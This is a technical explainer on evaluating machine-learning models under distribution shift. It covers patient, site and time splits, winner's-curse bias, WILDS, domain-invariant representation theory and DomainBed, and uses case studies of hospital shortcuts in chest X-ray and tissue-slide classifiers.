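A group split can also upset the balance of classes, because each patient's records must stay together. scikit-learn offers a compromise that starts with the patients whose records are most unevenly divided between classes and assigns each patient to the fold that best evens out the class proportions. The folds may be unbalanced even when a perfectly balanced split exists.

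### Picking the best of many pipelines

A clean group split is still vulnerable to repeated use. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* defends splitting by subject but calls the implicit reuse of test data the method's most important weakness. This reuse happens when developers change an algorithm's settings after seeing its scores on the test subjects, even if the algorithm was never trained on those subjects.

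Suppose 20 teams build classifiers that are all truly 65% accurate, and each team tests on its own random sample of 100 patients. Chance gives each score a standard error of about 4.8 points, and the best of the 20 will on average be about 74%. If only that team publishes, readers see an improvement of nine points that doesn't exist. (Teams that share test patients also share some of their luck, which makes the exaggeration smaller but lets it persist from study to study.)

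Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues measured this effect in Alzheimer's research in *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines* (2016). "Selection bias" here comes from selecting the winning method, whereas in Heckman's work it comes from which cases enter the sample. Their 264 pipelines combined different ways of extracting features from brain scans with six learning algorithms. They drew two separate groups of people from the same database, ranked the pipelines by cross-validation in one group, and checked the winner's score in the other. They repeated this 2,000 times with different groups.

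How much of the apparent gain from trying more pipelines was real depended on the difficulty of the task and the number of people. For telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, most of the gain was real once the sample exceeded 150. For predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within two years, less than half was real at any sample size. In that task, with 160 people, the best and worst pipelines differed by about 16 points in the group used for ranking and about 6 in the other group.

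The bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so small studies can report higher accuracies than large ones even when their models are worse. Mendelson and colleagues found signs of this in 55 published results for detecting Alzheimer's, where larger samples went with lower accuracy. Trying more candidates still slowly improved the winner's true performance, but readers can't trust the score used to pick the winner. A final test set that nobody has used for choosing gives a fair estimate, so the competition platform Kaggle keeps a second test set hidden until a contest ends.

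### Holding out sites, periods and groups

Splitting by patient estimates how well a model will do on new patients from the same source. To learn about other sources, developers can hold out a whole hospital, camera or country (a site split), or train on earlier data and test on later data (a time split). Shuffling would defeat the purpose of a time split because the test set could then include, for example, news stories published within hours of similar stories in the training set.

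Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, built a benchmark of ten datasets on such splits. They treat all the data as a mixture of domains. If P_d is the distribution of data in domain d, then

P_train = Σ q_d^train P_d and P_test = Σ q_d^test P_d

where the weights q are each domain's share of the training or test data. The domains themselves stay fixed, and only their shares change. This gives two designs.

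In the setting WILDS calls domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from training. One dataset has photographs of wild animals from 323 automatic cameras, with different cameras for training and testing. The usual metric is average performance over the test data. Importance weights can't help here, because each test domain's share of the training data, q_d^train, is zero, which leaves the ratio q_d^test / q_d^train undefined.

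In the second, subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training but its share may change. The metric is usually performance on the worst domain. If a_d is the model's accuracy in domain d, its accuracy on any mixture is Σ q_d a_d, which can never be lower than the smallest a_d. The worst-domain score is therefore a guarantee for users who don't know their future mix, provided the domains themselves stay the same. For the imaginary diagnostic classifier it would be 75%, its accuracy for patients over 60. In a WILDS dataset of online comments, a standard model for detecting toxic language was right for 92.2% of comments overall but only 56.0% in the worst demographic group. (Methods for raising such scores are a separate subject.)

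Some datasets combine both designs. In one, models identify land use from satellite images and are scored on their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. According to the Stanford AI Lab, where much of WILDS originated, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from after 2016. Differences in accuracy between regions appeared only when the test images came from the later period, so testing for each change separately would have missed the problem.

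### What to compare a held-out score with

A low score on a held-out domain may mean that the model has failed to adapt, or that the domain is difficult for any model. Let A(i, j) be the accuracy of a model trained on data i and tested on data j. The usual comparison breaks down as

A(train, train) − A(train, test) = [A(train, train) − A(test, test)] + [A(test, test) − A(train, test)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the drop in performance caused by the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs, with training on European fields and testing on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to detect even for a model trained on photographs from those regions.

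Few datasets have enough data from the test domains to train a model on them alone. Where they could, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture of data from the training and test domains, then tested it on the held-out domains. For wheat, this model scored 63.3% and the one trained only on the training domains scored 49.6%, so the North American images were not too hard to learn. For the animal photographs, they simply compared scores on familiar cameras (47.0) and new ones (31.0). That seems reasonable, because there are many cameras and they were divided at random, so neither group should be harder.

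These gaps don't indicate how often shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops in performance. They left out others, from fields such as autonomous driving and policing, when they found no substantial drop or traced the differences to other causes.

Researchers cannot always explain why a model performs worse on new data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on a stratified test set from its original collection of 9,860 patients, but 0.67 on a newer collection of 5,893 patients from the same institution, prepared in the same way. Earlier work had examined age, sex, immunisation, severity, equipment and dates, none of which accounted for the drop.

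The researchers then resampled the original training and validation data 200 times, retrained the model each time, and tested it on the same two sets of patients. On the original test set, the AUC averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.73. They suggest a lucky partition may have produced the earlier AUC of 0.76 and recommend that studies report results over many partitions.

The recommendation is sound, but the experiment only partly supports the explanation. The researchers sampled with replacement, so each new training set included about 63% of the patients, some of them repeated. Training on fewer distinct patients could by itself have lowered the scores, and none of the 200 models reached 0.76. The newer collection also remained harder, with an average of 0.66. When the researchers continued training the original model on part of the newer collection, its AUC on the rest was 0.70, not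 significantly better than 0.67. This procedure resembles the mixed training in WILDS, and the result suggests that much of the gap came from the difficulty of the newer cases, or from chance, rather than from the model's unfamiliarity with them.

### Re-splitting one corpus

Two hospitals differ in many ways at once, so holding one out rarely identifies the cause of a drop in performance. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) instead creates chosen differences within a single dataset. One function, c, describes each case by some property, and another, f, uses that description to assign the case to the "seen" or "unseen" part. For example, c can score traffic scenes for danger and f can hold out the most dangerous 15%. This is a deliberate selection shift, and the sensors and data format stay the same.

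They applied this to about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data, with a random split as the control. The models predict where road users will move next. The table gives the change between seen and unseen scenes, averaged across five models. Position error is the distance between the true final position and the closest of six predictions.

| Held-out scenes | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
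| Random (control) | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most bystanders | +21% | −22% |
| Most safety-relevant | +11% | +26% |
| Distinct road layouts | +13% | −5% |

The control makes it unlikely that ordinary variation between scenes caused the larger changes. But it doesn't separate shift from difficulty, because the random test set contains different scenes from the others. Dangerous scenes may be hard to predict even for a model trained on plenty of them. The road-layout result is stronger evidence of a shift, since errors rose even though the held-out roads were simpler, mostly straight corridors. The bystander test changes two things at once, because it holds out crowded scenes and also deletes the bystanders from them.

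The chosen properties are not independent either. Two random test sets of this size would share about 8% of their combined scenes, while the bystander and safety sets share only 1%. Holding out crowded scenes therefore also changes how many dangerous ones remain for training. Because Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per split, small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Reporting random and held-out scores together

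The driving results show why neither a held-out score nor the size of a drop is enough on its own. On the distinct road layouts, the error of a basic model that ignores the map and all other traffic fell from 8.0 to 7.7 metres, while that of Wayformer, a much larger model, rose from 2.7 to 2.9 metres. A reader who saw only these changes would prefer the basic model, even though its predictions were far less accurate. The errors on the distinct layouts would correct that choice, but without the earlier scores the reader would not know that Wayformer had got worse. Koh and colleagues therefore advise developers to report both kinds of score.

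A weaker argument for reporting two scores is that the true performance lies between them. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, which predicts survival from three blood samples from each of 24 minipigs, describes it as best practice to split both by record and by subject, because splitting by record overestimates performance and splitting by subject underestimates it. A split by subject is certainly unreliable with so few animals, but a score inflated by recognising individuals is of little use as an upper limit. In the walking-speed example, the score would be 50% when splitting by subject and 100% when splitting by record, and the 100% contains no information about new patients.

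In both the random and held-out splits, it is better to keep all of a patient's records on the same side, either training or test. The random split then measures performance on new patients from familiar sources, the held-out split measures performance on new sources, and leakage between a patient's records inflates neither score. An exception is a model that will be used only on people whose earlier records it has learned from, such as a monitor that a clinic calibrates for each patient. For evaluation, such a model should be trained on those patients' earlier records and tested on their later ones.

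The held-out part should likewise match the change that users expect. A hospital building a tool for its own future patients needs a time split, while a company selling to other hospitals needs a site split with as many held-out sites as it can get. The number of sites limits what the score on held-out sites can establish. Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, covers five hospitals and holds out one for testing, so its hundreds of thousands of images still provide only one example of a new hospital.

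## Domain-invariant representations, from 2006

Holding out a hospital or a camera measures how much accuracy a model loses on a new source. Other methods try to prevent that loss by changing the model's features, the quantities it computes from an input before assigning a label. If the source of a case can't be inferred from its features, a classifier trained on one source may also work on another. Features with the same distribution in every source, or domain, form a domain-invariant representation.

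The theory began in 2006 with *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. It covers a common situation in which developers have labelled data from a source domain but only unlabelled data from the target domain, where they want to use the model.

### A bound on the target error

Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target cases that a classifier h gets wrong. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that, apart from a term that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow,

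ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Developers can measure the source error, ε_S(h), with their labelled data.

The divergence, d, measures how much the input distributions of the two domains differ, as far as classifiers of the type in use can detect. Any two such classifiers disagree at some rate in each domain, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers. Estimating d requires no labels.

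The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of that type could achieve. Measuring it requires target labels. Suppose a second hospital's scans look exactly like the first's, but its database uses 1 for healthy and 0 for sick, the reverse of the first's. Then d is zero, but a classifier that is perfect on the source will be wrong about every target case. λ is 100%, which can't be detected from the unlabelled scans.

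The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a target case, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in the target than in the source, and whenever they disagree about a source case, one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors in the two domains. If the source error is 5%, ½d is 8 percentage points and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 16%.

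The 2006 version used a simpler distance, which researchers can approximate by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. If its error rate is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right.

Ben-David and colleagues tried this on a program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The labelled source was text from the *Wall Street Journal* and the target was biomedical abstracts. They compared three representations of the words:

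| Representation | Domain classifier's error | Source training loss | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3 million features | 5% | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| 200 random mixtures of them | 44% | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| 200 features from structural correspondence learning | 45% | 0.07 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes words by how often they occur with features that are frequent in both domains. It made the domains hard to tell apart while keeping the information needed for the task. Random mixtures of features made the domains equally hard to tell apart but lost much of the grammatical information, so low divergence alone is of little use.

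### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, used a domain classifier to examine benchmarks. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 image datasets to identify which dataset a new image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When they used only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The car pictures differed between datasets; for example, one dataset had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

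They also trained a classifier on each of six datasets to find images containing cars, and tested each classifier on all six. The average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a classifier ranks images with cars above those without, was 53.4 on a classifier's own dataset and 27.5 on the others. Each test set counts equally in both averages, so differences in difficulty between the datasets don't explain the drop. The drop varied by dataset. On Caltech-101, the classifier trained on that dataset scored 96.9 and the others averaged 39.4, while on LabelMe the figures were 34.0 and 28.5. On PASCAL, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored slightly higher than the one trained on PASCAL, 36.0 against 35.2.

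Torralba and Efros suspected several causes, including the choice of images, photographers' habits and inconsistent labels. They also tested whether the negative examples, the images used to define what is "not a car", were too narrow. When they added negatives from the other datasets to the test for locating objects, performance fell by about 20% on three popular datasets.

Later datasets were much larger, and their makers hoped they would be less biased. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) extended the comparisons to neural-network features. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the naming experiment with three huge collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A network trained on a million images from each collection correctly identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty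 machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

The network had not simply memorised its training images. When Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from one collection, accuracy on new images was about 33%, which is about what guessing would give. They also blurred, recoloured and shrank images from the real datasets to remove traces of file processing. Accuracy stayed at 68% or more, so they concluded that the network relied on more than those traces.

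Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. The collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing them for the network leaves marks that depend on the original size. When they gave trained networks computer-generated textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every photograph to the same small size before enlarging it reduced accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also grouped the photographs by content, using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and matched each group to a dataset. Only 47% of the images fell into the group matched to their own dataset.

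The experiments with textures and resizing are good evidence that file size explains part of the 84.7%. The grouping result is weaker, because the method divides images into the most distinct groups. If two collections both contain portraits and landscapes in different proportions, the groups will probably be portraits and landscapes, and neither will match a collection. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features identified the correct dataset 67% of the time, though it may have used remaining traces of file size. It is therefore still unclear how much of the difference lies in the content.

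The dispute matters for invariant features because a domain classifier responds to any difference it can detect. Removing the traces of resizing from the features should do no harm, but removing a difference in content may discard information the model needs.

Networks also still perform worse on datasets other than the one they were trained on. Liu and He trained a network without labels on each of six collections, and the network trained on a given collection always had the lowest loss on it. Training on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, gave the best average loss. Mixing sources is simpler than changing the features, but it requires data from many sources.

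### Training against a domain classifier

In 2016, Ganin and colleagues built the trade-off between source error and divergence into the training of a neural network. Their domain-adversarial network has a feature extractor, which turns an input into features, and two smaller networks that see only these features. The label predictor predicts the label and the domain classifier predicts the domain. Each training step works as follows:

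1. The feature extractor processes a batch of labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases.
2. The label predictor predicts the labels of the source cases, and its errors give a loss, L_label.
3. The domain classifier predicts the domain of every case, and its errors give another loss, L_domain.
4. The algorithm adjusts the label predictor to reduce L_label and the domain classifier to reduce L_domain.
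5. It adjusts the feature extractor to reduce L_label but increase L_domain.

The last step uses a reversed gradient. The gradient of a loss tells the algorithm how fast the loss rises as each of the network's parameters rises, and training normally moves each parameter in the opposite direction. Ganin and colleagues multiply the gradient by −α as it passes from the domain classifier to the feature extractor. A parameter θ of the extractor therefore changes by

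−μ (∂L_label/∂θ − α ∂L_domain/∂θ)

where μ is the step size. Suppose the two gradients are 0.3 and 0.5, α is 1 and μ is 0.1. The label loss alone would lower θ by 0.03. With the reversed gradient, θ rises by 0.02, which makes the domain harder to recognise at a small cost to label prediction. Ganin and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 to 1, because the domain classifier is unreliable early in training. Developers discard the domain classifier once training ends.

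If the domain classifier does no better than chance, the features may be invariant, or the classifier may be too weak to find the remaining differences. Developers can check by training a stronger classifier on the finished features. They have no similar check for λ because no step uses target labels.

### Matching statistics or classifiers

Correlation alignment (CORAL), which Sun and Saenko introduced in 2016, makes training simpler because it needs no domain classifier. A common version adds a penalty to the training loss when the features' means or covariances differ between domains. (Covariances measure how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.) But distributions with the same means and covariances can still differ in other ways.

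Invariant risk minimisation, from Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, instead looks for features on which the same classifier is best in each of several labelled training domains. The distribution of the features may vary between domains.

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated the idea with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* describes how to build it. Digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other. A random quarter of the labels are flipped, and each digit is then coloured red or green, usually to agree with its label. In the usual version, the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

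A model that uses only the digit's shape can be right 75% of the time in every domain. One that uses only colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The probability of each label given the colour differs between the training domains, so the best classifier based on colour differs too. Invariant risk minimisation should therefore reject colour and keep shape.

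Matching the distribution of the features wouldn't achieve this. About half the digits are red in every domain, so a representation that contains only the colour is already domain-invariant.

### When invariance does harm

Zhao and colleagues showed in 2019 that invariant features can force a model to make errors when prevalence differs between domains. Suppose 50% of the patients at hospital A have a disease and 10% at hospital B. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them reports disease in the same share of patients, r, at each hospital. Its error rate is at least |r − 0.5| at A and at least |r − 0.1| at B, so

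ε_A + ε_B ≥ |r − 0.5| + |r − 0.1| ≥ 0.4

The error rates at A and B add up to at least 40 percentage points. If the classifier is perfect at A, it reports disease in half the patients at B, where only a tenth are sick, so at least 40 of every 100 patients at B get a false alarm. Calling everyone at B healthy would be wrong for only 10 of every 100.

The alignment causes this error. If the disease looks the same at both hospitals, a classifier that uses the original scans could be right about every patient. The target-error bound still holds because the alignment has raised λ from 0 to at least 40%. If a less complete alignment lets the shares of positive reports differ by 10 points between the hospitals, the minimum sum of the two hospitals' error rates falls to 30%.

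Alignment can fail even when prevalence is equal. It could give the sick patients at A the same features as the healthy patients at B, and the healthy patients at A the same features as the sick patients at B. If half the patients at each hospital were sick, the two feature distributions would match, but a classifier that was perfect at A would misclassify every patient at B.

One reply is to align the features within each class, so that sick patients at A resemble sick patients at B, and healthy patients resemble healthy ones. The overall distributions can then still differ when prevalence differs. This works well if every domain has labels. Otherwise, developers must use the model's own predictions as the target labels, and mistakes in those predictions can align the wrong groups.

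Developers can also reweight the patients at A so that the weighted prevalence matches B's 10%, and then align the features. They first need to know B's prevalence, and the usual ways of estimating it from unlabelled data assume that each class's features have the same distribution in both domains. If that were true, there would be little need to align the features. When the scanner and the prevalence both change, developers would do better to label a small random sample from the target domain, which gives a direct estimate of prevalence.

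### DomainBed

If developers don't know where their model will run, they have no target data to align. They can only align several training domains with one another and hope the result carries over to a new one. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that it often doesn't. Many methods produced features that were invariant across the training domains but not on unseen ones. In other cases, invariance increased on unseen domains too, but the features became less informative about them.

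By 2020, researchers had published many methods for this problem but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine methods. The methods included domain-adversarial training, a version that aligns within classes, CORAL and invariant risk minimisation. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training domains and minimises the average loss.

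For every dataset, they held out each domain in turn and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table compares ERM's average accuracy on held-out domains with the best earlier published result.

| Dataset | Domains | Best earlier result | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
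| Rotated MNIST | Digits at six angles | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | Four photograph datasets | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The four VLCS datasets are among those Torralba and Efros compared, so the baseline did well on the same differences that had worried them.

The table's comparison is unfair because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used ResNet-18, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the larger ResNet-50 and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images. Some earlier methods might have improved just as much with the same changes. Their comparison under equal conditions is better evidence, and in that comparison too, ERM was as good as the specialised methods. In the published version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), a newer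 competing method had reached 87.8% on PACS, but ERM still had the highest average across datasets, even against the best competing published result on each dataset.

### Choosing the settings

Every method has settings that developers must choose, such as α in domain-adversarial training. Normally they would pick whatever works best on validation data resembling the test data, but here no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose:

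- use validation data from the training domains;
- leave out each training domain in turn and pick the settings with the best average on the omitted domains;
- use validation data from the test domain.

They don't consider the last a valid way to run a benchmark, because it uses information that developers wouldn't have. They limited it to 20 looks per method.

In Colored MNIST, the choice of validation data determines whether developers would select a model that uses colour or one that uses shape. On validation data from the training domains, a model that uses only colour scores about 85% and one that uses only shape scores at most 75%, so developers would choose the colour model. Leaving out one training domain at a time leads to the same choice, because colour predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time on the omitted domain. The shape model scores higher only on data from the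 test domain. If researchers use test-domain data to tune a new method but not the baseline, they may credit the method with a gain that came from the tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings.

Information about the test domain can also leak in through pretraining, since nearly all these networks start from weights trained on other images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) suggests starting from weights trained without labels, which leak less, and testing each trained model on several domains instead of one.

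### Benchmarks that don't penalise shortcuts

DomainBed's result might mean that invariance methods don't work, or that its datasets rarely contain the problem those methods address. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation.

They address spurious correlation, which *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines as a non-causal correlation in the training data that changes in the test data. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that learned to look for chest tubes. Doctors insert the tubes after diagnosis, so a model that relies on them can miss patients who still need a tube.

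If such shortcuts reduce accuracy in a test domain, models that rely on them should do better in-distribution and worse out-of-distribution than other models, as the colour model does in Colored MNIST. On many popular benchmarks, however, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line".

Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and found that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They then audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, Koh and colleagues' collection of held-out-domain benchmarks, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. If the shortcuts in a dataset still work in its test domain, a method that discards them loses useful information, so ERM has an advantage because it uses every correlation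 it finds.

The choice of domains can change the result even within one dataset. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes adding another domain to Colored MNIST. When colour usually agreed with the label in the new domain, the baseline methods still did far worse on the domain where that relationship was reversed than on the others. When the relationship was mostly reversed in the new domain too, accuracy was much more even across domains.

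The argument weakens DomainBed as evidence against invariance methods, but it isn't evidence that those methods work. A company whose new customers differ from its old ones in ordinary ways can still use a dataset with accuracy on the line to test how a model handles such changes. But a hospital worried that a model relies on chest tubes can't use the same dataset to rule that out. For that purpose, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend datasets in which some event, such as a pandemic, has changed the correlations. They also advise against averaging over datasets, since an average can hide the results from the few where relying on shortcuts lowers accuracy.

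Averaging within a dataset can have the same effect. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They found such subsets in benchmarks that show accuracy on the line overall, and some of the subsets contained more than half of the test set. The search could find small subsets by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for large subsets whose images share content.

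Training against shortcuts can also make a model worse on ordinary examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports an experiment with two models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The researchers replaced a growing share of ordinary training examples with ones containing misleading cues. Both models improved on new examples with such cues but got worse on ordinary ones, a decline that testing only on the first kind would have missed. The models may have learned new shortcuts.

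## Hospital data and changes of equipment, from 2018

If one hospital has many more sick patients than another, a model trained on medical images from both can score well by recognising which hospital each image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this shortcut in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

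| Source | X-rays | Mean age | Labelled with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 63 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 50 | 1.0% |

They trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai, from the NIH, or from both, and kept all the Indiana X-rays for testing. The next table gives the AUC on new patients.

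| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The last row looks odd, because the model scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but at most 0.805 within either hospital. The explanation is that AUC compares random pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. In 74% of the pairs, therefore, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other was at the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these pairs right, plus half of the pairs from the same hospital:

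0.92 × 0.80 + ½ (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.86

Zech and colleagues tried this rule, which ignores the images, and it scored 0.861. To reach 0.931, the pooled model must have ranked at least 97% of the Mount Sinai–NIH pairs correctly.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana is therefore mostly due to an inflated starting score. The pooled model did no worse at Indiana than within its own training hospitals, and it did better there than the models trained on one hospital. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

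### Recognising the hospital

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which varied between hospitals. The network could usually recognise an NIH image from most of its other regions too, so covering the tokens wouldn't have hidden the source.

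The same shortcut can exist within one hospital. Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department.

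A network that can identify which hospital an image came from may not use that information to predict disease. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital. Overall disease prevalence was 5% in every group, and the groups differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
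|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The AUC on the training hospitals rose as the prevalence of pneumonia became more unequal between them, whichever hospital had more. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict disease. The AUC at Indiana was highest for the balanced group, which suggests that the shortcut also made the models worse elsewhere, but the confidence intervals there are wide and overlap.

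The experiment isolates the link between hospital and disease, whereas the original comparison of hospitals mixes several shifts. Differences in acquisition made the hospitals recognisable from their X-rays, and the difference in prevalence made the hospital a useful predictor of disease. Prevalence differed partly because the patients did. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling was also looser at Mount Sinai than at the other two hospitals, because an X-ray there counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Giving all three hospitals the same scanner would not have removed the differences in patients and labelling.

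### Tissue slides from five hospitals

Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour dataset built by Koh and colleagues, consists of small square patches cut from slides of lymph nodes. Half the patches from each hospital contain a tumour, so prevalence does not vary between hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training patches, a fourth supplies patches for choosing settings, and a fifth supplies patches for the final test.

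Laboratories stain tissue with dyes to make cells visible, and earlier research attributes most of the variation between these hospitals to staining. For the final test, Koh and colleagues chose the hospital whose patches looked most distinctive, so results there may be worse than at a typical new hospital.

The table compares ordinary training on the pooled data with two invariance methods, CORAL and invariant risk minimisation, and with group DRO, which concentrates on the training hospital where the model does worst. It gives each method's average accuracy over ten runs.

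| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

A developer who chose the method with the highest accuracy at the fourth hospital would have picked one of the two invariance methods, and both did worse than ordinary training at the fifth. Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points between runs of the same method that differed only in their random starting points, so only CORAL's deficit is clearly larger than chance would explain.

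A little data from the new hospital helped far more. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the patches were not too difficult to classify.

More recent results with the same type of network show a similar pattern. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) needed an imperfect model as the starting point for a statistical method. Their model classified 96.6% of patches from the training hospitals correctly, but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. Its average prediction there was that 34% of patches contained a tumour, but the true share was 50%, so it probably missed many more tumours than it falsely reported.

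However, such a large drop isn't inevitable. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a different network, ResNet-50, on the same patches. The sensitivity and specificity they report correspond to an accuracy of about 93% at both held-out hospitals. The architecture or other differences in training may explain the smaller drop. Either way, the gap on this benchmark depends on how developers build the model as well as on the hospitals.

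### Matching protocols and resolution

The most direct remedy for acquisition shift is to prevent it by having every site use the same scanner settings, dyes and procedures. This assumes that the shift comes mainly from the factors the sites standardize.

Another dataset in WILDS shows that results can vary between runs of an experiment even when the laboratory and design stay the same. The biotechnology company Recursion ran the same experimental design 51 times in one automated laboratory, and models had to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells had received. They were right for 29.9% of images from new runs. When Koh and colleagues replaced part of the training set with other images from those runs, accuracy rose to 39.8%.

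Matching can also remove sicker patients from a dataset if they get a different procedure. If a hospital used only standard X-rays to match an outpatient clinic, it would drop its portable ones and lose the patients who were too ill to travel. This would replace an acquisition shift with a selection shift.

Developers can at least resample existing images so that each pixel represents the same distance. A tumour 10 millimetres wide spans 100 pixels if each pixel represents 0.1 millimetres, but only 50 if each represents 0.2. Without resampling, a network that has learned to judge size in pixels will make mistakes. Resampling is enough only if scale is the important difference, because enlarging a coarse image does not restore its missing detail.

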